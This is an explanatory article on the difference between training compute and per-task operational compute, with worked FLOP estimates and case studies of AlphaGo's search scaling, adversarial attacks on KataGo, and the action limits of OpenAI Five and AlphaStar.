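# Training compute and operational compute: why more thinking time or looser action limits is not scaling

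## What are training compute and operational compute?

Developers use computation to build a neural network, the kind of software behind chatbots and game-playing programs, and users need more each time they run it. *Training compute* is all the computation used to produce the finished network, including any used to generate its training data. *Operational compute* is the computation used to run the finished network on a task. Researchers also call it inference compute, test-time compute or runtime compute.

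In a forecast about AI, "scaling" in the narrow sense means training the same kind of system again with more compute, usually with a larger network or more data. But a trained network often also does better when it runs for longer or is allowed to act more freely, and whether a prediction about scaling comes true can depend on whether the forecaster counts these gains.

### Weights, training and the forward pass

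A neural network does arithmetic on a list of numbers in a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers, called weights or parameters, then adds up the products and passes the sums to the next layer, until the last layer produces the output. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

Hanada's (2026) university lecture notes, *Deep Learning for Physicists*, use the example of telling dogs from cats. A colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels is 30,000 numbers, three per pixel, which the network has to turn into a 0 for a dog or a 1 for a cat. With arbitrary weights, it will do no better than chance. So developers run it on photographs with known answers, measure its error, and adjust the weights to reduce that error. The adjustment needs a second calculation, the backward pass, which works back through the layers from the error to find which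 way each weight should change. Training repeats these steps a great many times. Developers then test the network on photographs not used in training before people use it.

Using a trained model doesn't change its weights. *Transformative AI and Compute*, an introductory series on the subject, describes a trained network as static. A user supplies an input, and the network processes it through steps that training has already fixed. This is true even of a chatbot that seems to remember the start of a conversation, because the software feeds the earlier text back in as part of the input.

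Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network predicts the next token, the software adds that token to the text, and the process repeats. A longer answer therefore takes more computation with the same weights.

### Counting the operations

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. It measures the amount of computation, not its speed. *Transformative AI and Compute* compares this amount to the distance of a journey, which takes more or less time depending on the vehicle. The totals are so large that people usually compare them in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025.

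Many published training compute totals are estimates by outside researchers. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* presents figures from the research group Epoch AI, with an error range for each. Estimates labeled "confident" may be off by a factor of three in either direction, and those labeled "speculative" by a factor of 31. A 20% difference between two models' training compute therefore usually means little.

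For language models there is a simple way to get such a figure. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set it out for the transformer, the standard design. Call the number of weights N. In a forward pass each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition for every token, which makes 2N FLOP per token. Training adds the backward pass, and that costs about twice as much again. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives the reason: at each layer the backward pass has to work out both how the error depends on the weights and how it depends on the layer's input, and each of those calculations costs about as much as the forward pass did. Two plus four makes 6N per training token. With D training tokens:

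- Training compute ≈ 6 × N × D
- Operational compute ≈ 2 × N for each token

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, still use both rules.

For example, a model might have 100 billion weights (10^11) and be trained on 2 trillion tokens (2 × 10^12), and a typical question and its answer might total 1,000 tokens.

- Training: 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.
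- One answer: 2 × 10^11 × 1,000 = 2 × 10^14 FLOP.
- Answers needed before the running total equals the training total: 1.2 × 10^24 ÷ (2 × 10^14) = 6 billion.

One answer uses a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but a popular service could produce the six billion answers needed to match it. The number of tokens needed doesn't depend on the model's size. Dividing training compute, 6ND, by the compute per token in use, 2N, gives 3D, so operational compute equals training compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens in use as it did in training. If the same model writes out a long chain of reasoning and each answer takes 100,000 tokens, 60 million answers are enough.

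The round numbers are close to those of a real system. DeepMind built Chinchilla to test how best to divide a training budget between weights and data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the model had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and the model would have to generate 4.2 billion thousand-token answers to use as much compute.

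Both rules are for dense models, which use every weight to process every token. Many newer models are sparse and use only some of their weights at a time, so for them N must be the number of active weights. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) defines N this way and also counts a token again each time training repeats it. Networks that process images usually apply the same few weights across the whole picture, so they do far more arithmetic than the 2N estimate, and Epoch AI recommends counting their connections instead of their weights.

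The 2N figure is also inaccurate for long texts because it omits the compute used to relate each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore this because they mostly worked with 1,024 tokens at a time. By their formula, the omitted compute equals 2N when the number of tokens in the text is about twelve times the network's width, which is how many numbers it carries per token from layer to layer. For a width of 10,000, that happens at 120,000 tokens, so the rule understates the compute needed for very long documents and very long reasoning.

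6ND also does not fully cover training compute as defined above, because it counts the passes over the training tokens but leaves out any computation that produced those tokens. Published totals usually cover the final training run and omit the trial runs before it.

### One task or all tasks

"Operational compute" can refer to the compute used for one task or to the total across all users and copies of the model. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, insist on distinguishing the two because the compute used for a single run is a technical property of the model, while the total also depends on how many runs people request.

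Their rule of thumb is that running a model once takes very roughly the square root of its training compute. The 6ND formula shows roughly why. Chinchilla had 20 training tokens per weight, so training took 6 × N × 20N = 120N² operations. The square root is about 11N, and a forward pass for one token takes 2N, which is the same general size. If developers keep this ratio and use a hundred times as much compute for training, each token takes only ten times as much compute to produce.

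Total operational compute can rival training compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* uses an early figure from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of 100 billion generated tokens a day, or about 36 trillion a year. A model of that period was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, and training on a token took about three times as much compute as generating one, so a year of operation used about as much compute as one training run. Those figures are now out of date. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found that demand for tokens was apparently growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply them.

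Developers who expect heavy use of a model plan for its training and operational compute together before they train it. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) calculate this total for a model with N weights as 6N operations per training token plus 2N per token of lifetime use, and look for the model that reaches a given quality with the least total compute. A developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-weight model and expects 2 trillion tokens of use can save 17% of the combined compute by training a 7-billion-weight model on more data.

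But a larger total operational compute does not improve any one answer, so a chatbot does not get better at chess by having ten times as many users. A system's abilities depend on the operational compute per task, and *inference scaling* means raising that amount to get better results. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that a developer who uses 100 times more compute on each task can serve only a hundredth as many tasks at once with the same chips. The compute per task also depends on what counts as a task, which could be a single move, a whole game, an answer or a day's programming.

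### Three ways to raise a score

Suppose a system scores higher than it did last year. Its developers may have produced new weights by training it further or training a larger successor. They may instead have kept the same weights and used more computation on each task, or loosened the limits on what the system is allowed to do.

A system can use more computation per task in several ways. A game program can use tree search to examine more possible sequences of moves before it chooses one, as AlphaGo did when it had more time. A language model can write out more intermediate steps, or make several attempts from which the user keeps the best. By the formulas above, ten attempts use ten times as much compute as one. The extra computation can improve results substantially. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran models on hacking exercises under different token caps and measured the length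 of task, in skilled human working time, that each could complete 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, without changing the model, increased this length from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for one recent model.

OpenAI Five, a system that played the team video game Dota 2, was limited in how often and how quickly it could act. Either the designers or the game itself can impose such an *action limit*. If it were lifted, the system might win more matches even though its network hadn't learned anything.

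Training has taken place if the weights changed, however slightly. If they did not, the gain came from more computation per task, looser rules, or quite possibly both, since a system allowed to act twice as often will probably run its network twice as often too. Raising AISI's token cap counts as adding computation per task because the cap limits computation, even though it looks like a rule about behaviour.

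The test also settles some cases that look like hybrids. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* lists this among the ways to make a system cheaper to run. Distillation produces new weights, so it is training, even though its purpose is to save operational compute.

Checking whether the weights differ works only for one change at a time. When OpenAI introduced o1, an early *reasoning model* (one trained to write out a long chain of steps before it answers), it published two charts of results on a hard mathematics test, which Ord reproduces. In one, the score rises with additional training, so the weights differ from point to point. In the other, the score rises with the computation spent on each question, and the weights stay the same. Comparing o1 with an older model that answers at once combines both effects,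 so the difference in weights does not show how much of the gain came from training.

### Elo ratings

Gains in games usually come in Elo points. The scale takes its name from the chess master Arpad Elo, and it turns the difference between two players' ratings into a prediction. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, then

A's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw counts half. In a game without draws this is simply the probability that A wins. A player rated 2,200 against one rated 2,000 has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 76%.

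Every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so equal gains in rating add less and less to a player's win rate against the same opponent. The first 200 points above an equal rival raise the win rate from 50% to 76%, and the next 200 raise it to 91%. Only differences in rating matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. In their work on the board game Hex, Villalobos and Atkinson gave perfect play a rating of 0, which puts every weaker program below zero. Ratings are also comparable only within the pool of players whose games produced them, so a Go program that has played only other programs cannot be ranked directly against human professionals.

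## What did more thinking time do for AlphaGo?

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played much better with more computation per move, even with the same networks. But each doubling of its hardware generally improved its play by less than the one before. In later tests, KataGo, a similar Go program, still made one blunder when given more than an hour of computation per move.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every possible game. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how AlphaGo chose the few continuations worth examining. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five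 games to none. This was the first time a program had beaten a professional in the full game without a handicap.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo had two main neural networks. The policy network gave each legal move in a position a probability. DeepMind first trained it on about 30 million positions from online games between strong players, until it predicted the human move 57% of the time. A second version then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. The value network estimated who would win from a given position. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play.

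AlphaGo combined these networks with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations by simulating many of them. Each simulation had four steps:

1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program followed moves already in the tree, each time taking the one with the highest score.
2. Expansion: at the edge of the tree it could add a new position, and the policy network gave each move from there a starting probability, or prior.
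3. Evaluation: the value network estimated the winner. The program also played the game out to the end with a very fast but crude move predictor, which is known as a rollout, and averaged the two results.
4. Backup: the program added this result to the running average of every move on the path.

The score in the first step was

average result so far + 5 × prior × √(all visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

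where a visit is one simulation passing through a move, and results run from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Suppose that after 100 simulations move A has a prior of 0.6, 90 visits and an average result of 0.10, while move B has a prior of 0.1, 10 visits and an average of 0.20. A scores 0.10 + 0.33 = 0.43 and B scores 0.20 + 0.45 = 0.65, so the next simulation tries B. When time ran out, AlphaGo played the move with the most visits.

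The example also shows why the same networks produce better moves with more simulations. At first the search mostly follows the policy network's prior. As visits accumulate, the results count for more relative to the prior, so a move that the network underrated can overtake the one it rated highest. The tree also grows deeper, and the averages come to reflect the opponent's best replies. With endless simulations, this kind of search converges on perfect play. Long before that, most extra simulations only confirm the move the program would have played anyway.

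### The hardware test

Silver and colleagues ran the same networks on different amounts of hardware, with two seconds per move. The networks ran on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once, while ordinary processors (CPUs) handled the rollouts and the tree. More chips allow more simulations in two seconds, as would more time per move.

| GPUs | CPUs | Search threads | Elo | Gain per doubling of GPUs |
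|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 40 | 2,181 | |
| 2 | 48 | 40 | 2,738 | 557 |
| 4 | 48 | 40 | 2,850 | 112 |
| 8 | 48 | 40 | 2,890 | 40 |
| 64 | 428 | 12 | 2,937 | 16 |
| 112 | 764 | 24 | 3,079 | 176 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 40 | 3,140 | 94 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 64 | 3,168 | 42 |

The last column shows each gain divided by the number of doublings since the row above. For example, going from 64 to 112 GPUs is 0.81 of a doubling, so a gain of 142 points becomes 176 per doubling.

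The gains shrink within the single-machine versions (the first four rows) and again within the distributed versions, which spread the search over many machines. The two groups are hard to compare directly because the 64-GPU distributed version had many more CPUs but only 12 search threads, the parallel processes that run simulations. AlphaGo gained 709 points from 1 GPU to 8, or 236 per doubling, and 278 points from 8 to 280, or 54 per doubling.

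The first doubling, from one GPU to two, probably exaggerates the value of extra simulations. With one GPU, forty threads shared a single chip for both networks, so the second GPU relieved a bottleneck. When the number of threads varied instead, with 8 GPUs and 48 CPUs throughout, the gains shrank more gradually. The five doublings from 1 thread to 32 added 190, 171, 101, 113 and 89 points. The smallest gains in the table may be noise. The 280-GPU version won 53% of its games against the 176-GPU version, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 67%.

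Adding hardware also differs slightly from adding time. Parallel simulations start before the others have finished, so they can't use one another's results, and extra seconds on the same chips should help at least as much as extra chips. The paper doesn't test this directly, since it gives identical ratings for the main versions at two and five seconds a move. AlphaGo won all five formal games against Fan Hui, with an hour of main time each, and only three of five much faster informal games. But Fan Hui also had less time in the informal games, so the match doesn't settle the question either.

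### Search and networks together

At five seconds a move, the full single-machine program was rated 2,890. The policy network alone, without search, was rated 1,517. By the Elo formula, a gap of 1,373 points means the weaker player wins about one game in 2,700.

But search without the two networks was no better. A version that relied on rollouts and simple pattern-based move predictors reached 1,457. Both versions were about 400 points below Crazy Stone, then one of the strongest commercial programs, while search and the networks together were far above it. So the 1,373-point gain from search depended on these particular networks, and adding search to worse networks should not be expected to produce the same gain.

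A further comparison shows training doing the work of search. One way to judge a position is to have the stronger, self-play-trained policy network play it out to the end many times and average the results. Silver and colleagues found that a single run of the value network came close to the accuracy of 100 such rollouts, with 15,000 times less computation. The factor is about what one would expect, since 100 games of 150 moves need 15,000 runs of the policy network. DeepMind had paid for this saving in advance with a week of training on 50 GPUs, plus the self-play games that supplied the data. (Researchers have since measured this kind of exchange rate systematically in the board game Hex.)

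The value network only partly replaced fast rollouts. With the policy network guiding the search, AlphaGo had an Elo rating of 2,177 when it judged positions by the value network alone, 2,416 with fast rollouts alone, and 2,890 with both.

### A more accurate network can lose

When thinking time is fixed, the search runs fewer simulations if the network is slower. Silver and colleagues compared policy networks of different widths, measured in filters. Each played against AlphaGo's standard 192-filter network, first without search and then with it.

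| Policy network | Human moves predicted | Time per evaluation | Wins without search | Wins with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 filters | 54.6% | 2.8 ms | 36% | 53% |
| 192 filters | 55.4% | 4.8 ms | 50% | 50% |
| 256 filters | 55.9% | 7.1 ms | 67% | 55% |
| 256 filters, eight orientations | 57.0% | 55.3 ms | 69% | 5% |

The smallest network lost most of its games without search, but it was competitive when search was added because it was faster. In the last row, the program ran the 256-filter network on all eight rotations and reflections of the board and averaged the outputs. This version was the most accurate predictor and the best player without search, but it lost 95% of its games with search.

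The last two rows have the same weights, so the difference between them comes entirely from how the program used its operational compute. Evaluating one position eight times was far less useful than evaluating more positions once each. Compute per move therefore doesn't determine playing strength, even for a fixed network.

A policy network's strength without search also may not predict how well it works with search. AlphaGo played better when its search used the policy network trained only on human games than when it used the version improved by self-play, even though the self-play version won more than 80% of their direct games without search. Silver and colleagues suggest that human players choose a wider range of promising moves, which gives the search more good options to explore.

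### What a game cost

Training AlphaGo on 50 GPUs took about three weeks for the first policy network, a day to improve it by self-play, and a week for the value network. That makes about 29 days, or 34,800 GPU-hours. A three-hour game on the distributed version's 176 GPUs could use at most 528 GPU-hours, if every GPU ran throughout. One game therefore used no more than about 1.5% of the GPU-hours used in these three training stages.

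This comparison is rough because it treats all the GPUs as equal, ignores the CPUs, and leaves out the 30 million self-play games that DeepMind generated for the value network. Still, AlphaGo used a very large share of its compute at run time. In the earlier chatbot example, it took six billion answers to match the training compute.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero, the successor that DeepMind published in 2017, learned without any human games. It used one network to choose moves and evaluate positions, and it dropped rollouts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports that in the final tournament it reached 5,185 Elo with five seconds of search per move on four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while the same network reached 3,055 without search.

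The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui ran on 176 GPUs and had a rating of 3,144 in that tournament. Better training brought AlphaGo Zero's network to within 90 points of that rating when it ran only once per move. But that training itself used a lot of search. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself, with 1,600 simulations per move in the standard setting, and the network learned to imitate the moves that the search chose. The search then used the improved network to choose better moves for it to imitate.

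Search still made AlphaGo Zero stronger, even with its better network. It added 2,130 points, compared with 1,373 for the single-machine AlphaGo, though the two programs ran on different hardware and played in different tournaments.

AlphaZero applied the same method to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Its tests come closest to isolating thinking time, because DeepMind cut AlphaZero's time but not its opponents'. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) reports matches in which the full time was three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. At full time, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws, and it still won the match with a tenth of the time. Against the shogi program Elmo, it won 91.2% of games at full time and 46% with a hundredth of the time.

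Ignoring draws, the shogi results correspond to a difference of about 430 Elo points for a factor of 100 in time, or roughly 65 points per doubling. AlphaZero could manage with a hundredth of the time because its network made its search so selective. At that setting, it searched about one position for every 40,000 that Elmo did. However, AlphaZero ran on four TPUs and its opponents on 44 CPU cores, so equal time did not mean equal compute.

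*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the study, plotted each program's rating against its time per move. AlphaZero gained more from extra time than Stockfish or Elmo did. The many draws in top-level chess compress the Elo scale, so gains in chess look smaller than gains in shogi or Go.

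### What search did not repair

Ratings against ordinary opponents measure typical play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested how KataGo would do against an opponent that looks for its weaknesses, by training other programs purely to beat it.

Against ordinary opponents, KataGo gained a lot from search, and its gains showed less sign of the slowdown seen in AlphaGo's hardware test. Each doubling of the visits per move raised the ratings of several KataGo networks by roughly the same amount. Wang and colleagues estimate that the strongest network gained about 1,440 points between 8 and 512 visits, or 240 per doubling. That took it from around the level of the world's top 500 players to more than 600 points above the best human. These ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so they could overstate the gain against other players.

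The first attack tricked KataGo into passing. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker arranged the board so that KataGo would lose if the game ended then. The attack won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. With 8 visits per move, KataGo lost only 15% of games to the standard form of the attack, and with 32 visits the attack no longer worked. The loss came almost immediately after the mistaken pass, so even a shallow search could foresee it.

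The second attack was much harder to stop. The attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured it. It won every game when KataGo played without search, and 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, which makes it far stronger than any human. It still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 games at 10 million, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Yet the attacker was weak enough in general to lose to human amateurs.

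KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it lost the ring, often until the last move. The search depends on the network to suggest moves and to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the network doesn't detect the danger to the ring, the search is unlikely to explore the moves that would save it.

KataGo's developers then added positions from the attack to its training. The retrained network defended well against the original attacker, but in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attackers that beat it, mostly with variants of the same trick. They also trained their own network through nine rounds of attack and defence, then attacked it. The table shows how often the strongest attackers won at two search budgets. The last column converts the change in win rate into the Elo points the defender gained per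 doubling of visits.

| Defending network | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins with more search | Defender's gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 97% | 72% at 10 million | 41 |
| Retrained, December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 | 70 |
| Retrained, May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 | 37 |
| Nine rounds of defence | 59% | 42% at 65,536 | 30 |

More search helped in every case, but by much less than the 240 points per doubling that KataGo gained in ordinary play at lower budgets. The higher budgets could explain some of this difference, so Tseng and colleagues compared how much extra search helped each defender against an attacker with how much it helped against a copy of itself on a fixed search budget. By this standard, extra search was not very effective for any of the defended networks against the strongest attackers.

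Other attacks did become less effective with more search. One won 81% of games against the nine-round network at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Replacing KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, a design from image recognition, did not remove the weakness. An attacker won 78% of games against the transformer at 65,536 visits.

Human amateurs can avoid the ring trap almost every time by first capturing the attacker's stones inside the ring. The May 2024 network had 1.4 years of training that included such positions, but at 65,536 visits it still lost most of its games to an attacker trained with 9% as much compute.

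## What would removing OpenAI Five's action limits have changed?

Removing OpenAI Five's action limits would probably not have changed much, at least without retraining. The system, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019, could act only on every fourth frame. Lifting that limit would have let the same network act more often, with no more computation behind each action. OpenAI reported no test of this, so the answer has to be inferred from how the system worked and from related experiments, including some on AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program.

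### How often OpenAI Five could act

In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy a building in each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a network of about 159 million weights, with a copy for each hero. The network took as input about 16,000 numbers describing the game and chose an action in a single forward pass. It kept a memory of what had happened so far but did not search through future moves. The only search came before the game, when a separate program compared 4.9 million possible line-ups to pick the heroes.

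The game runs at 30 frames per second. The network received an observation and chose an action on every fourth frame, or 7.5 times a second, which capped it at 450 actions a minute. OpenAI (2018) reported in June of that year that the network averaged 150 to 170. It therefore left most of its chances to act unused, although it may have acted more often during fights.

The same schedule determined OpenAI Five's reaction time. After an unexpected event, one to four frames passed before the next observation was complete. The game then ran for another four frames while the network computed its response. The total was five to eight frames, or 167 to 267 milliseconds, with an average of 217. Berner and colleagues compare this with about 250 milliseconds for people in laboratory tests, and think people are probably slower in a real game.

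Earlier versions reacted faster, averaging 80 milliseconds in June 2018. In July, OpenAI raised the average to 200 milliseconds to bring it closer to human level. OpenAI saw no evidence that this changed how the system played, and attributed the system's strength to teamwork and coordination more than reflexes. OpenAI probably made the change by adding the four frames of computing time, because without them the delay would average 2.5 frames, or 83 milliseconds. If so, the slower version ran its network exactly as often as the faster one. But OpenAI gave no win rates for the two settings, and the network kept training in the meantime, so its observation is weak evidence that reaction time didn't matter.

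OpenAI also let the network choose the exact frame on which each action took effect, by delaying it zero to three frames. The network never learned to use this option, and it did better when every action took effect at the start of the four-frame interval.

### Acting on every frame

Suppose OpenAI had kept the final weights and run the network on every frame instead of every fourth. What follows is inferred rather than measured, because Berner and colleagues list the same four-frame interval for OpenAI Five, its successor Rerun and the baseline of their smaller experiments.

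The cap would rise from 450 to 1,800 actions a minute. Reaction time would fall to two frames, or 67 milliseconds, provided the hardware could finish each forward pass within one frame. At two operations per weight, a forward pass takes about 3.2 × 10^8 FLOP. (The true figure is somewhat higher, because the network applies some of its weights to many units on the map in turn.) A game has about 20,000 steps and five heroes, so:

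- Acting on every fourth frame: 20,000 × 5 × 3.2 × 10^8 = 3.2 × 10^13 FLOP per game
- Acting on every frame: four times as much, or 1.3 × 10^14 FLOP per game

Even at the faster rate, one game would take less compute than the 2 × 10^14 FLOP that the 100-billion-weight chatbot in the earlier example used for one answer. Training OpenAI Five took at least 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP, enough for about 500 million games at that rate.

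AlphaGo's extra hardware let it examine more continuations before each move. Without the cap, OpenAI Five would get four times as many chances to act, but it would still choose each action in one forward pass. Lifting the cap would therefore mainly change how often the system is allowed to act. The small amount of extra computation would come from running a forward pass for each additional chance to act.

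Without its action limits, OpenAI Five could have reacted faster in fights, where a fraction of a second may decide whether a hero survives. But with the same weights, it could easily have played worse, because the network had learned to play at 7.5 steps a second. Its inputs include each unit's health over the last 16 steps, which would have covered half a second instead of two. Its memory would also have updated four times as often as in training.

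Retraining at the faster rate would fix the mismatch, but it would also change the weights. Each hour of practice would require four times as many forward passes and roughly four times as much computation to learn from them. OpenAI chose the four-frame interval partly to make its games run faster.

Giving the network control of a new action can lower its skill, as happened during training with "buyback", which is paying gold to return a dead hero to the game at once. A hand-written script originally decided when to buy back. When OpenAI handed this choice to the network, it at first chose worse than the script had. It also began to adapt its whole strategy to games in which both sides misused buyback, and its overall skill fell. OpenAI solved the problem by giving the network control of buyback in a gradually growing share of the training games.

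### Limits on heroes and items

OpenAI Five also played a restricted version of Dota 2, with only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and without several items that let a player control more than one unit at a time. Unlike the action cap, these restrictions reflected what the network had learned. Without more training, lifting them would only have given it heroes it had never played and items it had never used.

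It is hard to tell how much training a full set of heroes would have needed. In small early experiments, a pool of 80 heroes slowed learning by only about 20%. But OpenAI (2019) reported that after several weeks of training with up to 25 heroes, the system played the new ones only at about the 95th percentile of human players, too low for the match against the champions. In a blog post on that match, Irpan (2019) expected a larger pool to need a lot more compute. Irpan also pointed out that the program for picking heroes would not have worked with the full set, since it evaluated every possible line-up. With 117 heroes, there are about 2 × 10^16 possible line-ups.

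Rules could also make the game easier for the system. Each hero originally had its own invulnerable courier, a unit that delivers items. These couriers brought a steady supply of healing items, which let the heroes keep attacking when they would normally have had to retreat. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), the system had trained with the normal single, vulnerable courier for less than a week when it played at that year's world championship. It lost both games. OpenAI thought the system needed more training, bug fixes and less scripted play, and didn't blame the courier for the losses.

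### What training changed

Eight months later OpenAI Five beat the champions, OG, two games to none. OpenAI attributed the turnaround to eight times more training compute, which it measures in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. The table combines figures from Berner and colleagues with OpenAI's (2018) estimates for the earlier versions. The late August figure is inferred from the factor of eight.

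| Version | Training compute (petaflop/s-days) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | 11 | Beat amateur teams |
| 5 August 2018 | 35 | Beat a team of 99.95th-percentile players |
| Late August 2018 | about 100 | Lost to two teams of top players |
| April 2019 | 770 | Beat the world champions |
| Rerun, 2019 | 150 | Won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five |

The April 2019 version of OpenAI Five won 99.9% of its games against the version that lost in August 2018, a gap of about 1,200 Elo points. That somewhat exaggerates the improvement, because the games used a newer version of Dota 2 than the older network had trained on. Looser action limits explain none of the improvement, because the cap stayed at 450 actions a minute throughout and reactions became slower after June 2018.

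These compute figures cover only adjusting the weights. They leave out the forward passes used to play the practice games, which used about as many GPUs.

Rerun shows that training compute alone doesn't determine strength. OpenAI trained it from scratch in two months, using the final rules, code and network design. It used a fifth of OpenAI Five's compute and ended up at least 680 Elo points stronger.

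The original system had trained for ten months, during which its developers made more than twenty major changes to the game version, the network's inputs and the network itself. Each time, they used "surgery" to carry the old weights over into the new design so that they didn't have to restart training. But the network eventually levelled off below the strength that Rerun reached. Rerun also relied on what the developers had learned from the longer run, so reaching that strength took more compute than the 150 petaflop/s-days used to train Rerun.

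### AlphaStar's action limits

Speed matters more in StarCraft II, where each player runs an economy and an army that can include hundreds of units. AlphaStar, like OpenAI Five, chose its actions without search. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes the version that reached the game's top league in 2019. DeepMind limited this version to 22 separate actions in any five seconds and tested the effect of the limit in two ways.

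One test varied the action limit without changing the network's weights. A version of AlphaStar trained only to imitate human games played against itself under limits from zero to twice the standard, and the standard limit did not affect its performance. This is the closest published equivalent to lifting OpenAI Five's cap, and it supports the guess that the effect would have been small. However, a network that imitates people probably attempts actions about as often as they do, so a higher limit may have made little difference.

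In the other test, DeepMind trained agents under different limits, on one map and with one of the game's three races. It then rated them against a fixed set of other agents.

| Action limit, relative to the standard | Elo |
|---|---|
| No actions allowed | 0 |
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

(DeepMind's rating formula differs slightly from the usual one, and a given gap means a somewhat smaller advantage.)

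Halving the limit made almost no difference, while cutting it to 10% lowered performance by about 400 points. Surprisingly, agents trained with looser limits were also weaker. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that these agents may have spent their training refining their control of individual units and learned a narrower range of strategies. If so, the looser limits did their harm during training, and lifting the limit on an already trained network would not have the same effect.

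Speed without good decisions was not enough to win at StarCraft. The most successful earlier programs had superhuman abilities, such as issuing tens of thousands of actions a minute, but still couldn't beat strong casual players.

### Did speed decide AlphaStar's first matches?

An earlier version of AlphaStar had looser action limits and could see the whole map at once, except for areas the game hides from every player. In December 2018 it beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, by five games to none each. DeepMind (2019) announced the results in January and contrasted AlphaStar with earlier systems that relied on superhuman capabilities or simplified rules. Many viewers objected that AlphaStar had won through superhuman speed too.

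In the second game between AlphaStar and MaNa, AlphaStar's fastest actions were precise commands given in battle, while MaNa's came early in the game, when he was flicking between groups of units without giving them new orders (Korzekwa, 2019, *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*). The raw counts don't capture this difference, and they seem to favour DeepMind. AlphaStar averaged 180 actions a minute to MaNa's 270, and its rate over its fastest five seconds was 495 to his 615.

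Korzekwa then examined 15 games between professionals. Their five-second peaks in combat were mostly between 200 and 350 actions a minute, and he was not confident that anyone had exceeded 400 to 450 useful actions a minute. AlphaStar peaked near or above 500 in each of its five wins over MaNa. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, though he thought this was harder to prove than many critics assumed.

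*Did AlphaStar just click faster*, a forum post summarising a critique by Aleksi Pietikäinen, gives a higher count of more than 1,000 actions a minute for five seconds at a time. It also says humans can reach at most 500 for a second or two, but Korzekwa found professionals who exceeded 600 for five seconds by repeating simple commands. These counts mean little without a rule for which actions to include.

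In the forum discussion of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, a former semi-professional player rejected the whole complaint about AlphaStar's speed, arguing that being good at StarCraft largely means working out the right actions very quickly, so a faster player is a better one. This argument is more convincing for fast decisions than for fast physical execution, because AlphaStar sent its commands directly to the game and never had to aim a mouse.

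What counts as fair also depends on what the game is supposed to test. In the thesis *AlphaStar*, Choi (2020), one of the program's developers, uses chess as an example. Without time limits, chess depends much more on brute-force search, and with a one-microsecond limit it becomes a contest in writing efficient code. By the same logic, StarCraft without an action limit rewards precise control of units more and strategy less.

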